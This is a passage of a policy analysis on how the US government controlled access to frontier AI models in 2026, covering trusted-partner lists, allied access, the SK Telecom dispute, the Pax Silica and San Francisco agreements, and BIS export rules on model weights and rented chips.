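In mid-July CNBC reported that a new program called Gold Eagle would let a central government body decide which partners get new models. Companies would need the US government's agreement before including any partner in a launch. The lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval too, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

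A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases and said any dealings with the laboratories were voluntary. According to Quartz, the official added that the companies alone decide when to release a model and how widely.

The denial is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, or with Lutnick's own statement that Commerce had helped to approve Fable 5. It may be accurate in a narrow legal sense, because Commerce had withdrawn its order and the executive order did not require a laboratory to ask permission before adding an American customer. But a laboratory may treat a request as a rule if it expects trouble for ignoring it. CNBC's account is based on unnamed sources.

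Executive Order 14409 called for an AI cybersecurity "clearinghouse" through which agencies and companies would work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The order gave the clearinghouse no role in choosing who gets a model. Quartz describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse program. If it is the one the order called for, officials have greatly expanded its role.

### The unpublished framework

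A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the voluntary framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Staff presented it to selected companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration would share the details only with participating companies. The executive order requires the test of hacking ability to be classified, but it neither requires nor forbids publishing the rest.

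Some of the contents leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes the following:

- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had clearly defined neither condition.
- Developers submit a nearly finished model, and officials from several parts of the administration review it.
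- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees have limited use of it.

The leaks did not reveal who the trusted partners were. Axios could not establish whether they included any foreign governments.

The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that people defending the secrecy cited national security and the likelihood that the framework would keep changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test of a model's abilities, but said "there is no good reason to hide how the program works." This distinction seems right, because a published test might reveal which hacking techniques worry the National Security Agency, while an attacker learns little from an application form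 or a deadline for decisions.

In August a group of senators asked the administration to explain, within 30 days, its policy on limiting access. They wanted an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The framework was still private on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership of the trusted partner program might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but companies did not know how to join. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026).

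By then President Trump had also signed a public accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord, signed on September 29, is formally called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check them, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law.

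Officials met the signatories on December 3 to set deadlines. CNA (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by December 31, and minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. These steps concern how a company supervises its own models. None of the commitments reported from either meeting covers who may use a model, so the accord does not make the trusted partner program any clearer.

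### Getting on a list, and getting off

The government publicly described its lists in much less detail than Anthropic described Glasswing.

| | Project Glasswing | Annex A | GPT-5.6 preview | Trusted partners under the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic, in consultation with officials; government approval reported from July | Commerce | OpenAI proposed names; officials approved them or gave feedback | Developers and government together, under the executive order |
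| Size | About 50, then about 200 | More than 100 | About 20 at first | Unknown |
| Test for entry | An attack on the member's code could be catastrophic; the member meets security requirements | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Removal | Anthropic cut off one South Korean company, according to a source close to Anthropic | Lutnick could change the list at any time | Not public | Not public |
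| Appeal | None announced | None known | None known | None known; the executive order creates no enforceable rights |

Suppose a water company in Ohio wants early access to the next restricted model. It can ask the developer to nominate it, but it does not know what officials look for or how long they take to decide. If they refuse, they may tell only the developer, which has little reason to dispute the decision over one customer. The company could not sue under the executive order, which expressly gives no one any right to enforce it. It might have a claim under another law, but it would first have to find out that a decision had been made and who made it.

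Developers face similar uncertainty about when they may release a model to everyone. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. The framework may since have clarified the requirements for the companies involved, although Nolan's account of its undefined terms suggests otherwise.

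### Defenders first

The best argument for a list is that it gives defenders a head start. Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Hospitals and banks would be safer if someone had repaired the software they depend on by then. By Anthropic's count, Glasswing's first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, but Anthropic said the slow part was now checking, reporting and repairing them.

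Government involvement can improve such a list. Intelligence agencies may know about a customer's foreign ties when a laboratory does not, which was the worry about the South Korean telecommunications company. Officials who see several laboratories' lists can also notice when a customer refused by one laboratory applies to another.

Supporters also point to speed. Annex A let more than 100 institutions regain access to Mythos 5 before Commerce had decided what to do about Fable 5, and a Commerce spokesman told Semafor that the department had worked "diligently" to do this in two weeks. OpenAI accepted its list as the "strongest path to broader availability". But these comparisons make the lists look better than they are, because the alternative in each case was a restriction that the government itself had imposed or requested. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26.

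The lists of 2026 had between 20 and about 200 members, but Anthropic believes that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. Small organizations benefit when a large software vendor on the list repairs a product they use, but not when the flaw is in their own systems. They may also struggle to join a list themselves, since a rural hospital is less able than a Wall Street bank to find out how to apply.

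The head start may also be short. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, which came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat both on at least one benchmark, according to Quartz. Sacks responded, "This is how you lose the AI race." One benchmark does not establish that Kimi K3 could match Mythos 5 at hacking, but as rivals get closer, a list protects less and further disadvantages the American firms left off it. Sacks had already warned in June that limiting access would undercut the president's own AI strategy (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

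### Favoritism and pressure

Early access is worth money, and whoever controls the list decides who gets it. In a Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner imagines the administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or delaying a model that competes with one from a company in which the president's family has invested. He gives no evidence that officials have done either, but outsiders can't check because the list's membership is secret. Conner, who also wrote the October piece in *Lawfare*, concedes that the June action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

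Some people who want less regulation also object to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration had. Smaller laboratories worry that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved", which would favor the few companies that attended the August briefing.

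Critics also doubt that the companies consented freely. OpenAI called its limited release voluntary, but it agreed two weeks after Commerce had forced Anthropic's best models offline. The Center for American Progress considers that episode an implicit threat to every other developer. Kessler's remark to Congress about the tools BIS could use on companies that did not cooperate supports this reading. OpenAI could also have had ordinary commercial reasons to cooperate, since a short delay would hurt its business less than a dispute with the government, but in either case the customers excluded from the lists had not consented.

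*Locked Down*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, offers a more charitable explanation, attributing the restrictions to "mad executive scrambles" rather than malice. That fits June well, when officials drew up two lists on the same day by different methods and abandoned both within two weeks. Haste is a weaker explanation for August, when the White House had a finished framework and chose not to publish it.

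## Access for allied governments and companies

An ally that wants access to a restricted American model has no public office to apply to. Executive Order 14409 does not require trusted partners to be American, but it has no provisions for foreign partners. The framework that officials finished in August is not public. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that it was still unclear whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

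Until June 2026, allies got the Mythos models directly from Anthropic. A company or public agency could join Project Glasswing, and a government could arrange to test a model, as Britain did. The June order showed that the US government could cancel these arrangements in an afternoon. *License to model* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the US government as wanting unrestricted use of AI for itself, including in warfare, while limiting what foreign governments and companies can get.

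### Access before the order

Before June, only the American and British governments had access to Mythos Preview, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. The other users were about 50 companies and organizations, most of them American.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before that model's release and published an evaluation of Mythos Preview's hacking skills. The Cato Institute (2026) links to that evaluation for documented cases of Mythos Preview finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic benefits from giving government testers access because they look for weaknesses it would want to fix. But a British hospital that wants to check its own software gains little from these tests and needs its own place in Glasswing.

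Business Standard's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* reports that banks, regulators and governments in other countries asked for access to the model, or at least for briefings on the flaws it had found. The matter was urgent because Anthropic had announced that the flaws included some in every major operating system and web browser, which foreign institutions use as much as American ones do. Australian officials told local organizations to strengthen their defenses, and Anthropic reportedly briefed Australian government agencies without letting them use the model.

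The June 2 expansion of Glasswing met much of this demand. The Financial Times learned the names of many of the new members, including NATO and the financial networks Swift and Euroclear, and Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite* repeats them. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미, 앤트로픽 AI 수출 통제 이유로 K통신사 거론 촉각* give more detail on Japan and South Korea.

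| Ally | Access from | Who reportedly had it by June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Before June 2 | The government |
| European Union | June 2 | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and organizations in at least seven member states, including France, Germany and Italy |
| Japan | June 2 | The government and several financial institutions |
| South Korea | June 2 | The Korea Internet & Security Agency, Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom |
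| Australia | June 2 | The government and private companies, unnamed |
| Canada | June 2 | Unnamed organizations |
| India | June 2 | Unnamed organizations |

Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told reporters that the country was "very grateful" for the chance to prepare for threats to its financial industry. But the new members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could start, and Commerce sent its letter only ten days after the announcement. Some may have used the model little or not at all.

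### Who lost it, and who has it back

Anthropic's shutdown on June 12 cut off both Americans and foreigners. *미토스 수출 통제에 韓도 직격탄…정부 "파악 중"* (최, 2026) reports that South Korea's government and its companies in Glasswing lost access to Mythos, and that officials said they were still trying to establish the facts. Under the letter, an allied intelligence agency needed a license, just as a private subscriber did.

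The US government began to treat Americans and allies differently on June 26, when Annex A restored access to Mythos 5 for US institutions and their foreign staff but not for any allied government. Semafor reported that foreign governments and companies did not know when they would regain access to either model.

The controls ended four days later, but Mythos 5's return is harder to trace than Fable 5's. On June 30 Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to other members of Glasswing, "domestic and international". An update the next day said that access to both models was "now restored", but did not say for whom.

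*美정부, '앤트로픽 AI 수출통제' 해제…韓 글래스윙 협력 재개되나* (안, 2026) reports that the Korean government and companies had no confirmation beyond Anthropic's own announcement that day. In the second half of July, the National Law Review still described Mythos as limited to approved US institutions.

By July 1 no license was required, so Anthropic could legally have given Mythos 5 to a Japanese bank, but it had agreed to work with the government on who should get it. In one respect this left the bank worse off than a formal control would have, because it could not apply for a license or contest a refusal.

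A November report from Australia suggests that access widened later. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, which condenses a newspaper article, says the administration partly lifted its ban after "a couple of months". The formal controls lasted only 18 days, so the phrase may refer to a gradual return of Mythos, or it may just be imprecise. None of these accounts names an allied organization that has regained access to Mythos 5.

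### SK Telecom

The South Korean telecommunications company that worried the White House was SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, according to a WIRED report cited in *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* (James, 2026). The company joined Glasswing in the June 2 expansion and lost its access within days, before the order that shut out everyone else.

Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic took several days to give officials the names of the organizations it had added to the approved list. The administration started to consider export controls while it waited, and only afterwards confirmed that the Korean carrier SK Telecom was on the list. On this account, the delay started the dispute, and officials had begun to lose trust in Anthropic before they knew about SK Telecom.

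The White House then told Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom's access, and Anthropic did so at once, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. SK Telecom told Kyunghyang Shinmun that the claim that it had links to China was "not true at all".

Officials have not published their evidence. Press reports suggest three possible grounds:

- SK Telecom does some business in China, but very little. It had about $1.9 million in revenue there in 2024 and seven employees, according to the text of James' article on SoylentNews.
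- Its parent, SK Group, has large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. The Decoder adds that the group had a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009.
- All three big Korean carriers are thought to use equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in their wired networks, as Kyunghyang Shinmun reports.

The parent company's investments would be an odd reason to single out SK Telecom. The chipmaker SK Hynix belongs to the same group and joined Glasswing at the same time, yet none of these reports mentions an American objection to it. Huawei equipment would distinguish a carrier from a chipmaker. A breach of a carrier's network could also do wider damage, because the network handles other people's communications. But excluding carriers over Huawei equipment could also rule out carriers in several other allied countries. The other two Korean carriers can't be used for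 comparison because neither had access to Mythos.

On the facts reported, SK Telecom would have passed Anthropic's ownership test, because a Korean group owns assets in China and Chinese owners do not control the group. The concern is presumably that Beijing could threaten those assets to get the group's cooperation. That risk is real, but many of the largest companies in Japan, Germany and South Korea have factories or major customers in China. If such ties are enough for refusal, companies in allied countries can lose access to American models because of ordinary trade.

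The government can reasonably answer that officials may know things about SK Telecom that they cannot publish, that a mistake with a model that finds and exploits software flaws could do great damage, and that removing one company does far less harm than a worldwide ban. However, without a stated reason, SK Telecom cannot tell whether it should replace its network equipment or whether its parent would have to sell a business.

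Anthropic was still willing to work with SK Telecom after the order. On June 17, five days later, it opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry that named the carrier as a local partner.

### The argument at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, from June 15 to 17. At a lunch with President Trump and the heads of the main AI laboratories, French President Emmanuel Macron warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". According to the National Law Review, he meant damage both to economies that build on American AI and to the companies that sell it.

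Macron's argument was partly commercial. He said nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) quotes him calling it a "good thing" that American officials had recognized the models could be dangerous, but describing their response as "strictly nationalist".

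One answer to Macron is that customers already accept this risk, because any online service can close an account, and that they have few better models to turn to. Macron would also support some uses of a switch, since he wants to keep advanced models away from authoritarian governments. A provider that discovers a Russian officer using a French company's login needs to be able to cut off that account. His complaint is therefore strongest against a switch that cuts off whole countries without notice on one government's decision.

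Other Europeans criticised Washington more bluntly. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset", and that Washington was beginning an era of using its AI as a weapon against traditional allies. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the "kill switch" had shown that technological sovereignty "was never abstract". The European Commission warned that American export controls "should not be discriminatory".

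Some of the blame fell on Anthropic as well as Washington. Uljan Sharka, who runs the Italian AI company Domyn, said the administration had been "pushed and forced to take action" by the way Anthropic advertised its models' ability to find software flaws, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). In the same article, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that all countries should have the technology but that Europe also needs to catch up. European governments are partly responsible for their own dependence, and Euronews reports that they still disagree about how much to spend on reducing it.

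The summit's main proposal was a "trusted partners" scheme through which non-American users could get advanced American models. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron planned to use it to push for European access. According to a diplomat cited in Al Bayan's fuller version of the story, *ماكرون يبحث عن طريقة لتجاوز حظر ترامب على نماذج «أنثروبيك»*, governments would formally vet the partners to make sure they posed no risk to national security. Macron also wanted a "platform" on which democracies would set common standards and exchange information about cybersecurity.

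The partners could be countries or companies. If South Korea were a trusted partner, its government could decide whether SK Telecom was safe. This approach would give allies more say, but the United States would have to rely on their judgment of their own companies, which it was unwilling to do in June. If the United States instead vetted each company, disputes like the one over SK Telecom could recur in every allied country.

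Macron said he expected progress on access in the coming weeks. In their joint statement, as Japan Today describes it, the leaders instead asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

### Releasing at home first

American officials have never fully explained in public why US institutions should get Mythos 5 before allies, but they have given partial reasons. On the night of the June order, an official said the government had to secure its own systems first. Two weeks later, Commerce spokesman Benno Kass told Semafor that the department was working to keep America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security".

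If officials think that each new user adds to the risk of theft, they also have a practical reason to start with US companies, which are easier to supervise. American investigators can search a US company's offices, question its staff and prosecute them if they leak the model, but they need a foreign government's help to do the same in Seoul or Brussels.

Allies also benefit while they wait for access, because they can install the patches that American companies release for widely used software. But those patches don't fix software that a Japanese bank, for example, wrote for itself.

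The best reply is that American security also depends on foreign systems. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the Evian lunch that "our financial systems are interconnected". Swift and Euroclear, which joined Glasswing on June 2, are Belgian organizations that American banks use to send payment messages and settle trades. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory in AI hardware. An attack on any of these could hurt Americans, so a list limited to US institutions leaves out some of the systems the United States most needs to protect.

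*From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, argues that limits on releasing and exporting frontier models could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their own models abroad. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he claimed instead that the work with Anthropic had strengthened American dominance in AI.

Both effects depend on how long the delay lasts. A hospital in Lyon can probably wait two weeks while American agencies fix their own systems, and few customers would change supplier over such a short delay. A delay with no end date is harder to defend, because attackers may get comparable tools in the meantime and customers have time to find alternatives.

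### Priority for the Five Eyes

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, wants the United States to give priority to the Five Eyes, its intelligence partnership with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In the November report summarized by Head Topics, she says the administration was wrong to withhold Mythos from these partners, since the United States relies on them. She also calls for a unified "Western stack" of software tools.

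The proposal has a practical advantage because the five governments already share some of their most sensitive intelligence, so they have secure channels and vetted staff. A signals intelligence agency such as the Australian Signals Directorate could probably meet strict conditions for using Mythos 5 sooner than an agency with no history of such sharing.

That advantage, however, applies to intelligence agencies, which are a minority of the organizations that need the model. An Australian water company does not become more secure because its government belongs to the Five Eyes. A strict order of priority would also put New Zealand ahead of Japan, France and South Korea, whose banks and factories matter more to the world economy. Anthropic's June 2 list, which ranged from Sweden to India, was instead based on where the infrastructure is.

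David Wroe, who works on AI security at the organization Good Ancestors, welcomed Trahan's comments but understood why American companies and officials want to be careful about access to such powerful tools. Wroe said the United States should build AI infrastructure in other trusted countries, and that Australia would benefit from hosting some. Anthropic is considering Australia, among other countries, for a data center to train its models.

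A data center would bring Australia investment and perhaps some influence. But it would not protect Australian users from another order like the one in June, because the EAR would still apply to an American model hosted in Sydney.

### Building or downloading an alternative

Several governments concluded from the June order that they need models Washington cannot withdraw. Macron said that France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify" and that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. An industry source quoted in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *앤트로픽 ‘AI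 수출통제’ 해제…미·중 AI 경쟁은 더 격화* urged South Korea to build up its own AI in case Washington treats frontier models as strategic assets.

The National Law Review argues that this independence is mostly an illusion. By its figures, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. American organizations released 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, while no other country released more than eight. Outside those two countries, France's Mistral comes closest to the frontier, but its best model still falls short of it, though it is strong for an open-weight model.

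Many national models are also built on models from other countries. The United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Singapore moved its SEA-LION model to a Qwen base. South Korea reportedly dropped the internet company Naver from its national program for using components that were not independently developed. Nearly all these projects need Nvidia's chips, whose export the United States can also control.

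A downloaded model can protect a country against losing access to AI even if the country still depends on foreign suppliers in other ways. Once Singapore has downloaded the weights of an Alibaba model, neither Alibaba nor any government can switch off its copy remotely, whereas access to an American subscription service can be cut off. Singapore may miss later improvements and have trouble buying new chips, but the model will keep running on the machines it already owns.

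The value of a substitute model as insurance against lost access depends on the task. A ministry that uses AI to translate documents loses little if its model is a year behind the best. A bank that uses AI to look for security holes may lose a great deal, because attackers with a better model can find flaws that the bank's model missed. Mythos-class models matter most to allies for this kind of security work, where home-grown substitutes are weakest. Chinese open-weight models are the closest alternative for some buyers, but using them means depending on Chinese developers instead.

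### The export program and Pax Silica

The June order came less than a year after President Trump made the spread of American AI a national goal. In July 2025 he signed an executive order that created the American AI Exports Program. The program invites groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips and data-center equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care and education. The government selects packages to support and can offer diplomatic help and financing, including loans and loan guarantees.

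The two policies can coexist in principle. The program's packages have to comply with US export controls, so buyers never had a promise that the models would stay available. The government could also sell allies chips and slightly older models while holding back the few that are best at hacking. But a country that builds its hospitals' software around an American package expects to get better models as they appear, and the June order gave it reason to doubt that it will.

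The administration's main group of technology partners is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips to energy. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, launched it in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. According to VOA (2026), its stated aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use it as leverage. Members also support "a shared and trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors", according to a copy of the founding declaration from the Lithuanian government.

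Helberg has been open about the commercial side, saying in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that winning the AI race required making American-led systems "the global default". He also complained that America's opponents were using dependency "as a leash". Europeans made a similar complaint about the United States after June 12, though American officials justified the order as a security measure.

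Membership of Pax Silica did not exempt countries from that order. Japan, South Korea and Australia, members from the start, lost access to Mythos with everyone else. On June 25, while the controls were still in force, the State Department hosted a Pax Silica summit in Washington where 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes the statement's main commitment as preferring pro-growth policies to strict regulation of AI. The day after the summit, Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 only for American institutions.

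After the summit, Pax Silica had 24 countries, plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Bean acknowledges these criticisms but still views the group favorably.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that the declaration uses the term "super intelligence" because President Trump had ordered the government to call AI by that name. A footnote in the declaration says that some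 participants use the term to mean artificial intelligence.

Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration in full. The signatories agree that economic security depends on protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy systems and communications networks. The technology includes software and knowledge essential to AI supply chains, and is covered if its theft or transfer to hostile actors would give them a significant military, intelligence or economic advantage. The signatories call safeguarding both "a shared endeavor" and say it is important to cooperate in enforcing their respective policies.

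They also resolve to set up working groups. The State Department's introduction proposes five, on pro-innovation policies, AI adoption in key sectors, supply chain cooperation, supply chain security hubs, and security and resilience. The declaration itself sets no deadlines and creates no exemption from export controls.

The word "access" appears twice. The signatories recognize the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" in the opening clauses, and later reaffirm their cooperation in protecting technology and infrastructure from "undue access". The first phrase might help a diplomat who is asking for Mythos 5, but it doesn't commit any signatory to providing a model. The second is more specific and could cover the weights of an American frontier model. Allies have therefore agreed to help protect this kind of technology without gaining a right to use it.

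A defender of the declaration could argue that protection has to come first, because the United States is more likely to share a model with countries that have agreed on what needs guarding and how to enforce the rules. SK Telecom, for example, lost its place because officials did not trust its connections. The working groups on adoption and security would be well suited to agreeing on vetting standards that a foreign company could read and meet.

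But many of the allies that complained most in June are outside this arrangement. Canada, France, Germany, Italy and the EU did not sign, so only three of the G7's seven members are taking part. New Zealand did not sign either, so only three of the Five Eyes countries are included. If the working groups ever negotiate access to models, South Korea and Japan will be able to raise their companies' cases there, while France and Canada will have to make their own arrangements with the United States.

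## Controls on copies: model weights, open models and rented computing power

The United States deleted the only entry for AI model weights on its control list four days after ten governments agreed in San Francisco to help protect sensitive technology. BIS had written the entry in January 2025 and never enforced it. The rule that deleted it took effect on November 19, 2026, and put new controls on rented time on advanced chips in other companies' data centers, which a rival also needs to build a model.

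### The entry for model weights

The entry, ECCN 4E091, was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) describes the rule's controls on model weights as the first ever.

According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the entry covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) or more operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Fine-tuning and other later training counted toward the total, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), so a developer could not stay under the threshold by training in stages. The entry did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or the code around it.

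BIS counted operations because it considered them a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A developer can work out the number before training ends, and it does not depend on anyone's choice of test. But developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computation, so a model could reach the frontier without crossing a fixed threshold. The number also does not show what a model is good at or what safeguards it has. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so an entry for weights would have treated them as one item.

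Exporting covered weights to any country required a license. BIS would presume denial for most countries and approval for 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and eleven other European countries. Companies based in these places could often avoid applying under License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes how the exception worked for chips. The exception was also available for the listed weights, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

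Unlike Commerce's June 2026 letter, the Diffusion rule therefore treated a laboratory's partner in Toronto differently from one in Moscow. But its list of partners was short, and included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. It also left out India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, five of the nine countries that joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration.

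BIS also claimed authority over some models that no American had trained. Under a "foreign direct product" rule, the EAR can cover an item made abroad if certain American technology went into making it. BIS applied this to model weights by treating the data center where a model was trained as the facility that produced them. If a company in Warsaw trained a large closed model on a cluster of controlled Nvidia chips, its weights could be subject to the EAR, and the company would need a license to send them to another country.

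The entry excluded any model that its developer had "published" in the EAR's sense. WilmerHale cautions that whether a model qualified depended on its license, since a developer may let people download a model but forbid them to pass it on. A laboratory therefore needed permission to give its weights to a single company in Warsaw, but not to publish them to the whole world.

### Unenforced, then removed

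BIS announced the Diffusion rule on January 13, 2025, and published it two days later. The rule took effect immediately, but BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* gave companies 120 days, until May 15, to comply with most of it.

On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Kessler, the head of BIS, told staff not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden Era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The administration objected that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

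The text of the EAR stayed the same after that announcement, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* pointed out at the time. An agency has to publish a notice in the Federal Register to change its regulations, and BIS had not done so. Many commentators still date the end of the rule to the announcement, partly because BIS titled its press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Even National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a detailed guide to the November 2026 rule, says that BIS rescinded the Diffusion rule in 2025.

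It stayed the same for another eighteen months. On November 16, 2026, BIS filed the rule that removed ECCN 4E091, and the rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, the regulations still contained an entry for the weights of advanced closed models, but BIS had told its staff not to enforce it. Enforcing it would have reversed a policy the administration had publicized. It also would not have restricted Anthropic's customers, who never receive the weights.

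The November rule also removed License Exception AIA and the foreign direct product rule for weights. No entry on the Commerce Control List now describes model weights, and a laboratory copying its model to a server in Toronto faces no license requirement based on what the model is or how much computation was used to train it.

BIS still has jurisdiction over unpublished weights in the United States if they count as technology or software. It can require a license based on who will receive them and can impose that requirement by letter. Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two powers in the June letter, one over emerging technologies and one over military-intelligence uses. Neither depended on the deleted entry. A laboratory can no longer look up a threshold to see whether its next model is controlled, but it may still receive a letter the day after release. The government gave up more control over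 foreign models. A company in Warsaw that trains its own model on Nvidia chips no longer has to worry that the weights count as a product of American technology under that rule.

### Renting chips in a third country

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. In October 2023 BIS also barred exporters from sending such chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS did not expressly say whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented time on it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the largest importers of advanced chips, and National Law Review attributes much of this to data centers that served Chinese customers remotely.

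One such business was Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of the scandal over which Nvidia's chief executive lost his job in November 2026. It supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Investigators also suspect it of diverting chips to China itself. In a letter described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centers.

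When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion rule, National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* (2025) concluded that no American export control would restrict renting out computing power once the rule was formally rescinded.

BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers rented computing power. It is an interim final rule, which means it takes effect before the public has commented. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the statement suggests that officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

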